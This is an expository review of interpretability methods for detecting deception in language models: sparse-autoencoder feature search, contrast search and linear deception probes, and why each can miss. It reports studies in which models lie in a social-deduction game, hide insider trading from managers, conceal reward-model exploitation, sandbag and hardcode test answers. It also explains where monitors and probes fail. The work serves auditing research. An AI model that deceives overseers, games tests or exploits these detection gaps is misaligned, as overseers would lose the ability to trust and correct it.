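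Several different models can write the labels. In April 2025 Lin added GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku to the models that users can choose to write a label. Two features that respond to much the same thing could therefore have labels in different styles, and so rank differently in a search.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched a hosted service called Ember on 23 December 2024 for two of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. According to Goodfire's documentation, the search function compares a query with the feature labels and returns ten features by default. Another function, rerank, takes a set of features the user already has and reorders it by relevance to a query. In the documentation's example, that set comes from a third function, which finds the features that best distinguish two groups of conversations. Used this way, the query can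 reorder or shorten the set but can't add features, so the result depends less on the query and more on the conversations. In April 2025 Goodfire added a note that Ember had grown into a general-purpose platform. Its current product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, promotes a platform called Silico, with access on request.

Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours, though safety researchers could request access to them by email. The precaution makes sense because Ember can also strengthen features, but the removed features are the ones a safety auditor is most likely to want. No query wording can retrieve them. A search for "malicious intent" would still return the ten closest features that remain. Those results might be stable across synonyms, and an auditor who didn't know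 about the filter could easily take that stability as a sign of a thorough search.

### What changes a label

The choice of examples can change a label even when everything else stays fixed. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, labelled a codebook, a set of vectors that each represent a recurring pattern of activations. For each entry, they drew three independent samples of 25 excerpts and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite name the pattern in each. At least two of the three names agreed for 422 of 796 entries (53%). For the rest, either the excerpts had no common pattern or the name depended on which excerpts the model saw. Codebook entries are not SAE features, so the rate for SAE features may differ. But a search index that stores one label from one sample doesn't show whether a second sample would have produced the same label.

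Labels also differ in how general they are. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes a Gemma 2 feature whose 89-word label listed days of the week and time ranges. The pattern could be described in 14 words, roughly as a response to temporal information in formal event announcements. Both descriptions are accurate, but a query such as "official announcements" will probably match the short one better. Trying to fix this by showing the labeller more text can make labels vaguer, according to earlier work cited by Liu and Deng (2026) in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*

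Developers can score labels to find the bad ones, usually by checking whether a model that sees only the label can predict which texts activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this, notes that these scores favour broad labels when the non-activating texts are chosen at random. The label "deception" scores well against random texts about football and cooking, even if the feature responds only to betrayal in novels. EleutherAI therefore also tests labels against text from similar features, which is harder and closer to what people searching the labels need.

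A high label score doesn't guarantee that a feature responds whenever its label applies. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features with label scores above 0.9 that did not activate on any of the new passages written to activate them. For three of them, the passages may be at fault, because they began with the intended trigger.

A feature's label also depends on the labelling method. Meng and colleagues trained a language model to label a feature from its decoder direction, the vector that the feature contributes when the SAE reconstructs the model's activations, instead of from text that activates the feature. They trained their best version on 48,000 filtered labels from Neuronpedia and tested it on features it hadn't seen. Its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of features in the stricter of two broad test sets. Agreement fell to about 25% for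 directions from a late layer of the same model, and was below 7% in the smallest model's last tested layer. The method was trained to imitate the existing labels, yet it described many features differently. Some of this disagreement must be error by the new method, and the Neuronpedia labels are not ground truth.

Some features may not suit a verbal label. Liu and Deng looked at which words each feature makes the model more likely to produce. In two sizes of Gemma 2, about a quarter of the features favoured a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". The exact share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but their test did pick out features with real effects. In 88–100% of pairs, removing one of these features changed the score of its associated word more than removing a comparable feature did. Other features may have more effect on where later layers direct their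 attention. The usual pipeline labels these too, based on the text that activates them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which describes EleutherAI's labelling pipeline, found that scoring features by the effect of intervening on them explained some that existing methods missed.

### How much of a list should survive a synonym

No known published study measures how much the results of label searches overlap when the queries are synonyms. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) comes closest, but it tests a different kind of search. It identified features for five personality traits by running example texts through a model, then checked the same features using paraphrased texts. The features for all five traits still passed the selection thresholds, but the test doesn't show whether other features would have ranked above them after the paraphrasing.

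As a rough model, suppose an index holds 65,000 labels whose embeddings are spread evenly in all directions. The labels' scores for two queries then follow a joint normal distribution, with a correlation equal to the cosine between the queries. The tail of that distribution determines how many features to expect in the top 10 for both queries.

| Cosine between the two queries | Expected features in common, out of 10 | Overlap |
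|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 5.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |

Two queries that most people would call synonyms could therefore share only about half of their results. The number of dimensions doesn't affect this overlap, because it changes the spread of the scores and the size of the shifts by the same factor.

Real labels are spread unevenly, which could make the overlap higher or lower than estimated. If a dozen labels contain the word "deception", they will probably score well above everything else and stay on the list. But text embeddings often share a common component that raises the cosine between any two queries without affecting the order of the features, so a cosine of 0.95 may reflect less agreement than the estimates in the table are based on. Anyone with access to a label search could measure the actual overlap in an afternoon.

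The weakness with negation described earlier can affect both the query and the labels in a label search. If an index uses an encoder with this weakness, a feature labelled "refusal to mislead users" will rank high for "misleading users", although strengthening that feature should make the model mislead users less. The auditor may well want to see such a feature, but needs to read its label carefully before drawing conclusions. Auditors can easily test an encoder for this weakness by embedding a few such pairs.

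Few synonyms are interchangeable, and single safety words are ambiguous. "Manipulation" can refer to data or objects, and "falsehood" is also a term in logic. A label search has no context to determine which sense the auditor means, so a phrase such as "manipulating a person through lies" is a better query than "manipulation".

### A lying game that the deception features missed

*The Secret Agenda* is useful because DeLeeuw and colleagues tested the features their search returned. They searched for features with labels about deception, then checked whether these features were active while a model lied and whether changing them stopped the lies.

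Their game adapts the board game Secret Hitler. The model reads a transcript of five invented rounds and has to give a speech in the sixth. It is secretly the Fascist Leader and wins if the others elect it president. Two players demand to know which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying but nobody enforces them, and the prompt begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once. So did all six that played a version that replaces the politics with snails and slugs.

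"At least once" is a weak standard, since the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. Grok 3 lied in only two of its ten trials. The researchers had no budget for computing and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They acknowledge that, because the models were told to win, the results can't support any claim about models lying spontaneously. This matters less for testing a feature search, which only requires clear lies.

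The researchers found the features by searching about 16,000 Gemma Scope features with keywords such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". The features for "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies, as were the two deception features described earlier. It is especially surprising that the political feature was inactive, because the model was telling a falsehood in a political speech. These features were also inactive in selected transcripts from another experiment, in which an AI stock trader lied to its managers about insider trading.

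The paper labels the one reliably active feature "secrecy in interactions" in the main text and "secrecy in relationships" in an appendix. The game's rules repeatedly mention secret roles, so the feature may have been responding to the subject of the game. Comparing its activation on lies and honest answers within the same game would show whether it was.

DeLeeuw and colleagues did not vary their queries systematically or count how many results the keywords shared. In the appendix, they do describe three features, including the secrecy one, as "consistently flagged", which probably means that several keywords returned them. If so, agreement between the searches did not distinguish the active feature from the two inactive ones.

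For the steering test, the researchers switched to Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's dashboard, so they were not steering the features that had stayed inactive in Gemma. They hand-picked more than 100 features with labels about deception, lying, scheming, hidden agendas, identity and reporting, and set them to the minimum or maximum. The model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. It lied at both settings of the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". As a control, the researchers turned down features for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas, which showed that the dashboard could suppress a topic.

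The appendix lists three exceptions.

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying, but left the model barely coherent.
- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess its guilt in the style of a public apology.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that had not otherwise led it to.

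A search for any synonym of "deception" would have missed the feature labeled as articles and linking words. The other feature's label describes the victims of deception, but strengthening that feature made the model lie.

### Insider trading without labels

In a separate analysis, DeLeeuw and colleagues looked for features without using a query. They built 149 prompts from the insider-trading experiment and sorted a Llama 70B model's responses into those that made the trade, those that found it but held back, and all others, which they counted as refusals. They then ranked the features by

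|mean activation in trading responses − mean activation in refusals|.

The paper mapped activations in two dimensions for two sparse autoencoders, one with labelled features for an 8B Llama model and one without labels for the 70B model. In both, trading and refusal formed visibly separate clusters. It concludes that features taken together can carry a useful signal even when their labels don't.

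That conclusion is reasonable, but the signal may have little to do with deception, because making an illegal trade is not in itself a lie. The most discriminating features in the 8B model had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Trade execution code patterns" and "Securities market regulation". A response that places an order contains quantities and trading code, so these features may reflect only what each kind of response looks like. The paper's heat maps show features selected because they differed on the same 149 prompts, so some separation is guaranteed. The maps of clusters avoid that problem, but they would also separate responses by topic or format, and the researchers did not report how well the features predict behaviour on new prompts.

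### Why the labelled features failed

The labels may correctly describe text about deception but not the model's own deception, because most text that involves deception is about other people's. A feature that responds to stories of betrayal can be correctly labeled "deception and betrayal" and still be inactive when the model says "I am a Liberal". This explanation fits the inactive features well. It would also explain why features for visible topics, such as bananas, behave as their labels suggest, since the behavior those labels describe is mentioning the topic.

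The queries may also have been too narrow. All four keywords are abstract nouns with related meanings, while the behaviour in the game is a false claim about one's own allegiance. Features for group membership, persuasion or playing a role might have mattered more. The researchers looked beyond deception in the steering test, but the successful confession feature suggests that some useful features have labels nobody would think to search for. If the dashboard used Goodfire's filtered index, other useful features may have been missing from the search entirely.

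Steering might have been too weak or too crude. It can remove a topic such as bananas from a text, but to prevent a lie it has to change a decision while leaving the model able to play. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that features for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them breaks both, which would fit the incoherent outputs. Setting a feature to zero also has no effect if the feature is already inactive, so the failure of suppression provides little evidence about features that weren't active.

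There may be no single deception feature to find. The model could lie by combining features for its role, its goal and what the other players believe, all of which it also uses when it is honest. Suppressing three features together occasionally worked, which supports this explanation, although damage to the model's general ability would produce much the same result.

The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but a modest extension could. Researchers would have the same model tell lies and truths in the same game, find the features that separate the two, and test them on new games before reading their labels. If one feature separated them well and had an unexpected label, the problem would be the labels or the queries. If only a combination of features separated them, better wording would not have helped. From the present evidence, I suspect that the difference between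 text about deception and the act of deceiving explains most of the inactive features, and that the steering results are weak evidence either way.

### Audits in which features led to a hidden trait

Other audits have had more success with features. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game found the model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and further training had taught it to conceal this. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), the game was meant to judge auditing techniques by how well they helped with the diagnosis. Garg and colleagues report that learned activation features were among the techniques that helped uncover the objective.

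Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which allowed many more attempts. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning. In one run, an agent using interpretability tools began to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking with the model. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

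Features had to meet a lower standard in these audits than in *The Secret Agenda*. A feature only had to give the auditor a clue to check in conversation, even if it wasn't active during every lie and didn't control the behaviour. The clues also concerned concrete topics, such as bottled water, which are more like bananas than deception. The reported success rates compare sets of tools rather than queries, so they can't show how much the choice of search terms mattered.

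Sheshadri and colleagues tested this use of features on a larger scale, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Their SAE tool worked without a typed query from the AI investigator. It ran 50 general prompts through each model, collected the most active features from Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, and gave the investigator the labels from positions where the labels shared a theme. In one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the tool and in 8 of 16 with it. Labels about AI governance and criticism of government had led it to ask about AI policy.

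That case was selected from 56 models. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the tool's favour in about one comparison in 130, so the result could be luck, though the relevant labels make a real effect more likely. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes out of 16, and overall the SAE tool provided little benefit on any type of model. One reason was that the investigator didn't always know how to use a good label. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, the tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

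*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The auditors didn't use SAEs during the game because training them for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, already knowing the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's SAE and read the labels of the most active features. For two of the sandbagging models, these included programming errors, hedging and refusal. The researchers disagreed about whether this would have helped the auditors during the game. Someone who searched the labels for "deliberate underperformance" would probably not have found a feature for programming errors, however many synonyms they tried.

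## Searching by running example text through the model

An auditor can avoid labels by giving the model a deceptive passage and recording which features become active. The results depend on how the features behave rather than on how a language model described them. But most of the wording in the passage has nothing to do with deception, and it affects the results too.

### From a passage to a ranked list

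A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an SAE computes an activation for every feature at every token. For a 200-token passage, an SAE with 65,000 features computes 13 million activations, nearly all of them zero. A search tool has to turn each feature's 200 activations into one score before it can rank the features.

Goodfire's software offers four scores: the number of tokens on which a feature is active (the default), its mean activation, its highest activation and the sum of its activations. Neuronpedia sorts by highest activation by default. If the user selects particular tokens, it sorts by the sum of the activations on those tokens. In its documentation, the example is a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*, and selecting the two words of the title changes the results and puts a feature for the word "Great" first.

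The tool that Lin introduced in April 2025 can hide tokens and features that crowd out other results. One such token is the marker at the beginning of a text, which can have very high activations. The tool can also filter out features that are active in too many texts. Because general features are active more often than specific ones, a strict setting for this filter could hide a feature for deception and leave one for forged signatures.

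An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of score matters. In one conversation, a log shows that a backup failed, but the assistant tells the user, "The backup has finished without any errors." In a second, the log shows that the backup succeeded, and the assistant gives the same answer, which is now true. The table covers the answer's eight tokens.

| Feature | Tokens active | Peak | Mean, false answer | Mean, true answer | Difference |
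|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer backups | 6 | 9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Start of a sentence | 1 | 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Reassuring the user | 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Report contradicts the evidence | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Ranking the features active on the false answer by peak activation puts the sentence-start feature first, while ranking them by mean activation or by number of active tokens puts the backup feature first. The feature the auditor wants comes last by both peak and mean. It reaches the top only when the auditor subtracts the activations on the true answer, which removes the backup feature completely.

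### Subtracting matched honest text

This subtraction is called contrast search. In practice, an auditor would use many passages of each kind and compare the averages. Goodfire's version returns two lists, each containing the features more associated with one set of conversations than with the other.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used a version that also considers how much each feature varies. They compared texts that reason step by step with texts that don't. For each text they took a feature's highest activation, and then they ranked the features by Cohen's d:

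d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

Ranking by d can place a feature with a small, consistent difference in means above one with a larger but more variable difference. For example, a feature whose means differ by 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a d of 3, while one whose means differ by 2, with a standard deviation of 4, has a d of 0.5.

Contrast search removes only what the two sets of texts have in common. If the honest text in the backup example were a recipe, the backup feature would have a difference of 5.0 and return to first place. If the auditor instead kept the failed backup and changed the answer to "The backup has failed with several errors," the topic would cancel, but features for success and failure might lead the list because the two answers use different words. Keeping the answer the same and changing the log avoids this,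 although the difference between the logs could still affect the results, because the model has read them by the time it answers. The earlier comparison of insider-trading responses with refusals had a similar weakness.

### How wording returns through the examples

Ma and colleagues tested whether contrast search had found features for reasoning or only for words that often accompany it, such as "wait". They took the 100 highest-ranked features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated it and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they no longer activated it, and no feature passed every test.

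The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response. Their standard is also strict, since a feature for "wait" could still play a part when a model reconsiders its answer. But the result clearly shows the risk of naming a feature after the difference between two sets of texts.

Ma and colleagues offer a possible reason, using a simplified model of SAE training. Suppose every reasoning text adds the same cue to the activations, with strength 1. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and has the same total strength, but it is spread over 100 directions, so it typically contributes about 0.1 in each. A common way to make an SAE sparse is to penalise the sum of its activations. In this model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each activation and sets any activation smaller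 than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while the varying part survives only about 5% of the time in each direction and loses about 99% of its squared strength. Real training is more complicated, and the researchers present the model as motivation for their tests, not as proof.

A search for deception could easily have the same problem. People deceive each other in many ways, but stories about deception share phrases such as "she must never find out". If a language model writes all the deceptive passages, they may also share phrases that the model uses often.

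The text around a passage also affects which features the passage activates. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 short prompts in six ways and ran them through 27 SAEs from eight language models. They compared the features active at the same token before and after each change.

| Change | Example | Overlap | Active features lost |
|---|---|---|---|
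| Irrelevant sentence in front | "The office window was closed before lunch." | 0.38 | 47% |
| Distraction in front | a remark about bicycles, to be ignored | 0.36 | 49% |
| Instruction in front | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format label | "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 48% |
| Punctuation | an extra comma | 0.69 | 19% |
| Substituted word | "Maya" → "Olivia" | 0.78 | 13% |

Simple formatting turned off nearly half of the active features, far more than replacing a word did. The comparison counts every feature active at one token, including very weak ones, so a top-10 list for a whole passage may be more stable. The results also don't show the effect of using a synonym, because the substituted words could change the meaning.

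Averaging over more examples won't necessarily remove these effects. For each prompt and kind of change, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features that had shifted strongly and mostly in one direction. On new variants of the same kind, these features shifted in that direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features. If all the deceptive passages are chat transcripts and all the honest ones are encyclopedia articles, a contrast search will keep finding features for chat even if the auditor adds more passages. Giving both sets the same format should remove much of the problem.

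### Features that stay silent on similar text

Even a well-chosen feature may fail to activate on some passages that express its concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* defines a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. To estimate this, the researchers collected 15 short excerpts for each feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them. They did not give the model a label for the feature, because a vague label could have led it to write texts that did not fit the feature. The feature's score was the fraction of the new texts that activated it.

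Of 1,347 easily interpreted features in an SAE with a million features, all but 82 (6%) activated on more than half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 activated on no more than a fifth. Flaws in the new texts rarely explained the failures. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83% of genuine excerpts.

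Average sensitivity was lower for larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. Both ranges probably overstate sensitivity across all features, because the researchers excluded rare features and features that needed more context than a short excerpt provides. These exclusions removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. A feature for a model's own deception might well be rare and need context, so it could easily have been excluded.

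*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied rarer features and used paraphrases instead of new texts. Its SAEs keep only the k features with the highest scores for each input. In GPT-2, a small, old language model, common features nearly always survived a paraphrase. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the survival rate fell from 65% to 50% as k rose from 32 to 128. Quadrupling the size of the SAE while holding k fixed made almost no difference.

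This seems to conflict with the results for larger SAEs, where size mattered and more active features went with better sensitivity. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Huang and colleagues used much smaller SAEs and averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, which search tools don't normally do. The effect of k may therefore not apply to the SAEs that auditors use.

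They explain that a feature disappears when a paraphrase pushes its score below a competing feature's, so the features closest to the cut-off are the most likely to be lost. In GPT-2, paraphrasing removed 94% of the active features in the group nearest the cut-off and 0.6% of those in the group farthest from it. An auditor can therefore expect the strongest results in a list to survive rewording much better than the weakest.

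### One concept, several features

A search can also return different features for synonyms because the SAE has divided the concept among several features. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one. For example, a single feature for mathematics may be replaced by separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm as long as the auditor finds all the features.

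Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general feature still exists, but it doesn't activate when a more specific one applies. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A feature for "short" activated instead, and it also carried the information that the word begins with S. Setting the "short" feature to zero made the model much less likely to name the right first letter. After the researchers removed the "begins with S" part from the feature, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

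Absorption happens because it makes the representation sparser. Suppose a general concept and a specific one are perpendicular directions of length one, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Two separate features need a total activation of 2 to represent both concepts. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can represent both exactly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training that penalises total activation therefore favours the combined feature, and the general feature stays inactive when the specific concept is present. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial SAE and found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones. They warn against relying on a single feature to track deceptive behaviour.

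An SAE might have a general feature for deceiving someone and specific features for fraud and impersonation, each of which has absorbed part of the general concept. An auditor who runs the sentence "The adviser deceived the widow about her savings" finds the general feature. If the auditor instead runs "The adviser swindled the widow out of her savings", the fraud feature is active and the general one is not. Both searches correctly report which features were active, but the SAE has no single feature that covers both sentences.

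The mix of examples affects how a contrast search ranks features. Suppose that 50 of 100 deceptive passages involve fraud, 30 involve impersonation and 20 involve neither. Suppose also that each group activates only its own feature (fraud, impersonation or general deception), always at 5, and that all three features are inactive on the honest text. The average differences are then 2.5 for fraud, 1.5 for impersonation and 1.0 for general deception. An auditor who monitored only the general feature would miss 80 of the 100 passages. If 20 passages involved fraud, 20 involved impersonation and 60 involved neither, the general feature would rank first, at 3.0.

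Newer designs may reduce the problem. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct activations from only the first part of their feature list, which encourages them to keep general features intact. Lin tested one such SAE on 427 words that begin with "z", and a single feature was active on all of them. In that test, Lin didn't check whether the feature was also active on other words, and a first letter is much easier to define than deception. Like the other types of SAE, Matryoshka SAEs became less sensitive as they got larger.

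### Retraining the SAE as a yardstick

To judge how bad an overlap of 0.38 between two wordings is, it is useful to compare it with how much the features change when researchers retrain the SAE on the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

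The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of their 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. If a share s of each SAE's features has a match in the other, the overlap (shared features divided by all distinct features) is s/(2 − s), which gives 0.27 for Pythia and 0.18 for Llama.

By this measure, retraining changes the features more than most rewording does. If features in a top-10 list were as likely as any others to have a match in the retrained SAE, only three or four of the ten would return. The comparison is rough because the rewording figures cover features active at one token, while the retraining figures cover all the features in an SAE. A fairly similar pair that falls below the 0.7 cut-off also counts as completely different. The results depend on the type of SAE too, as those trained with an older penalty on total activation had more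 matching features after retraining than those that keep the k highest scores.

Features without a match in the other SAE can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a good label score, but its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites two further studies that found similar instability. An auditor with only one SAE may therefore miss a relevant feature however they word the query, because that SAE never learned it. Comparing the SAEs in Gemma Scope won't reveal the full variation, because they all started from the same random seed.

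### Are SAEs better for finding unknown concepts?

These weaknesses matter more for some purposes than for others. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts researchers hadn't thought of than to detecting or steering ones they can already name. They were responding to poor results that had led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAEs lower priority. In one evaluation of 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting a model or training it further also worked better than steering it with SAE features. In each of these tasks, the researchers specified the concept in advance.

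An SAE has a disadvantage at such tasks because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. Its advantage is that it provides a long list of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues cite a study that used SAE features to generate hypotheses about what makes people click on news headlines, and it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE. In another study, a feature for "rabbit" was active before a model began the line of verse that would end with that word, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme.

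Unreliable features matter less in this kind of work because researchers can check the concept without them. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can mark which headlines mention protests and test the idea directly, even if the feature missed half of those headlines.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge two replies. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, so being better at discovery has limited value. Others think the division is too sharp, and results on known concepts have been improving. The work on reasoning features raises another problem, because a feature that researchers discover through contrast may turn out to track a word such as "wait". Peng and colleagues would answer that the independent check is meant to catch this.

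That answer is weaker for deception, because a lie can read exactly like a true report, whereas anyone can see whether a headline mentions a protest. A safety search also falls between the two categories, because the auditor can name the trait but doesn't know how the model represents it. SAE features can suggest where to look, as they did in the audits that uncovered hidden behaviour. But an auditor who already has reliable examples of a model being honest and deceptive can train a probe directly on the activations, and on present evidence the probe will usually be the better detector.

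## Building a deception detector from a pair of instructions

Verified examples of a model deceiving someone are scarce, but anyone can instruct a model to be deceptive. Researchers therefore train a classifier to tell from the activations whether the model received an honest or a deceptive instruction. The classifier gives them a direction in activation space, which an auditor can use to monitor the model's answers or to look for features that point the same way. The method needs no feature labels or embeddings, but the result still depends on the wording of the two instructions.

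### From two sentences to a direction

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) developed these probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The method has four steps.

1. Start a conversation with an instruction. The default honest one is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The deceptive one replaces "honest" with "deceptive".
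2. Insert the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases. The model doesn't write this reply.
3. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Train a logistic classifier to tell which instruction was present.

The classifier turns an activation vector x into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where training sets the vector w and the number b. The vector w is the direction. To check a new answer, the auditor averages over its tokens and computes the score, which is higher when the activations look more like those under the deceptive instruction.

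Each statement appears under both instructions, so its topic can't help the probe. Cutting the last five tokens removes another clue, which is whether the statement fits the instruction. A reply that begins "The blue whale is the" could still end in "largest" or "smallest", but a complete, truthful reply fits the honest instruction and conflicts with the deceptive one. Without the ending, the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction itself has changed.

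Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUCs above 0.96 for their probe on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. They also found that the probe sometimes flagged honest answers and partly detected whether a situation was related to deception. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues give the second instruction of the default pair as "a deceptive person" in their main text and as "a dishonest person" in their appendix. An auditor would want to know whether that substitution matters.

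### Which choices affect the probe

To find out which choices matter, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the reply tokens used and the layer. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUC each choice accounted for.

| Source of variance | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
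| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Reply tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

An analysis of variance gives each factor's share of the variation in AUC. For the instruction pair, it replaces each probe's AUC with the mean AUC of all the probes trained with the same pair. The pair's share is the sum of the squared distances of these replacement values from the overall mean, divided by the same sum for the original AUCs. The other factors' shares are calculated the same way.

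The share depends on which alternatives the researchers chose to compare, as a small example with invented AUCs shows.

| Instruction pair | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| B, about another kind of deception | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| C, a rewording of A | 0.88 | 0.84 |

In an experiment with only A and B, the instruction pair explains 96% of the variance and the layer 4%. With only A and C, the pair explains 20% and the layer 80%. Changing the layer causes the same 0.04 drop in both experiments, so the layer's share is larger in the second only because A and C are more alike than A and B.

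The real experiment compared three of Gemma's 42 layers, all in the middle or later part of the model. Its instructions could vary much more than its layers. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs, 23 from a taxonomy of deception and 34 that framed honesty and dishonesty in different ways. Seven of the 23 were controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking or taking a question literally. A probe built from a pair about jokes should be bad at detecting lies, and including such probes would increase the instruction pair's share. The account of the experiment doesn't list which pairs it used.

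The result also depends on the test answers. The AUCs for this analysis came from 50 answers in each of three test sets. In one of these sets, the model tries to convince a user of something false, and the default probe already scored 0.984 on the full set. Hardly any pair could do better, so most of the variation there must have come from pairs that did worse. A variance share also can't be converted into AUC points without the total variance, so an auditor can't work out from the 70.6% how much a bad choice of words would lower the AUC.

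Natarajan and colleagues found that the instructions matter much more than the facts, and they conclude from this that the probes detect the intent to deceive. But the method would produce that pattern anyway. If an activation is roughly the sum of a part due to the fact and a part due to the instruction, the fact part is the same in both classes and only the instruction part separates them. Changing the facts should then make little difference, regardless of whether the instruction part represents an intention or just the words of the instruction.

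### Matching the instructions to the deception

The taxonomy, from a 1991 volume edited by Druckman and Bjork, lists 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment, forgery and overt lies. Natarajan and colleagues wrote one instruction pair for each kind and tested the probes on ten sets of answers. Five of the sets come from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie.

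The default probe had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single pair, which the researchers chose in advance using separate answers, reached 0.721. When they chose the best taxonomy pair for each test set after seeing the results, the mean was 0.797. The gains varied widely.

| Test set | Default pair | Best taxonomy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
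| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

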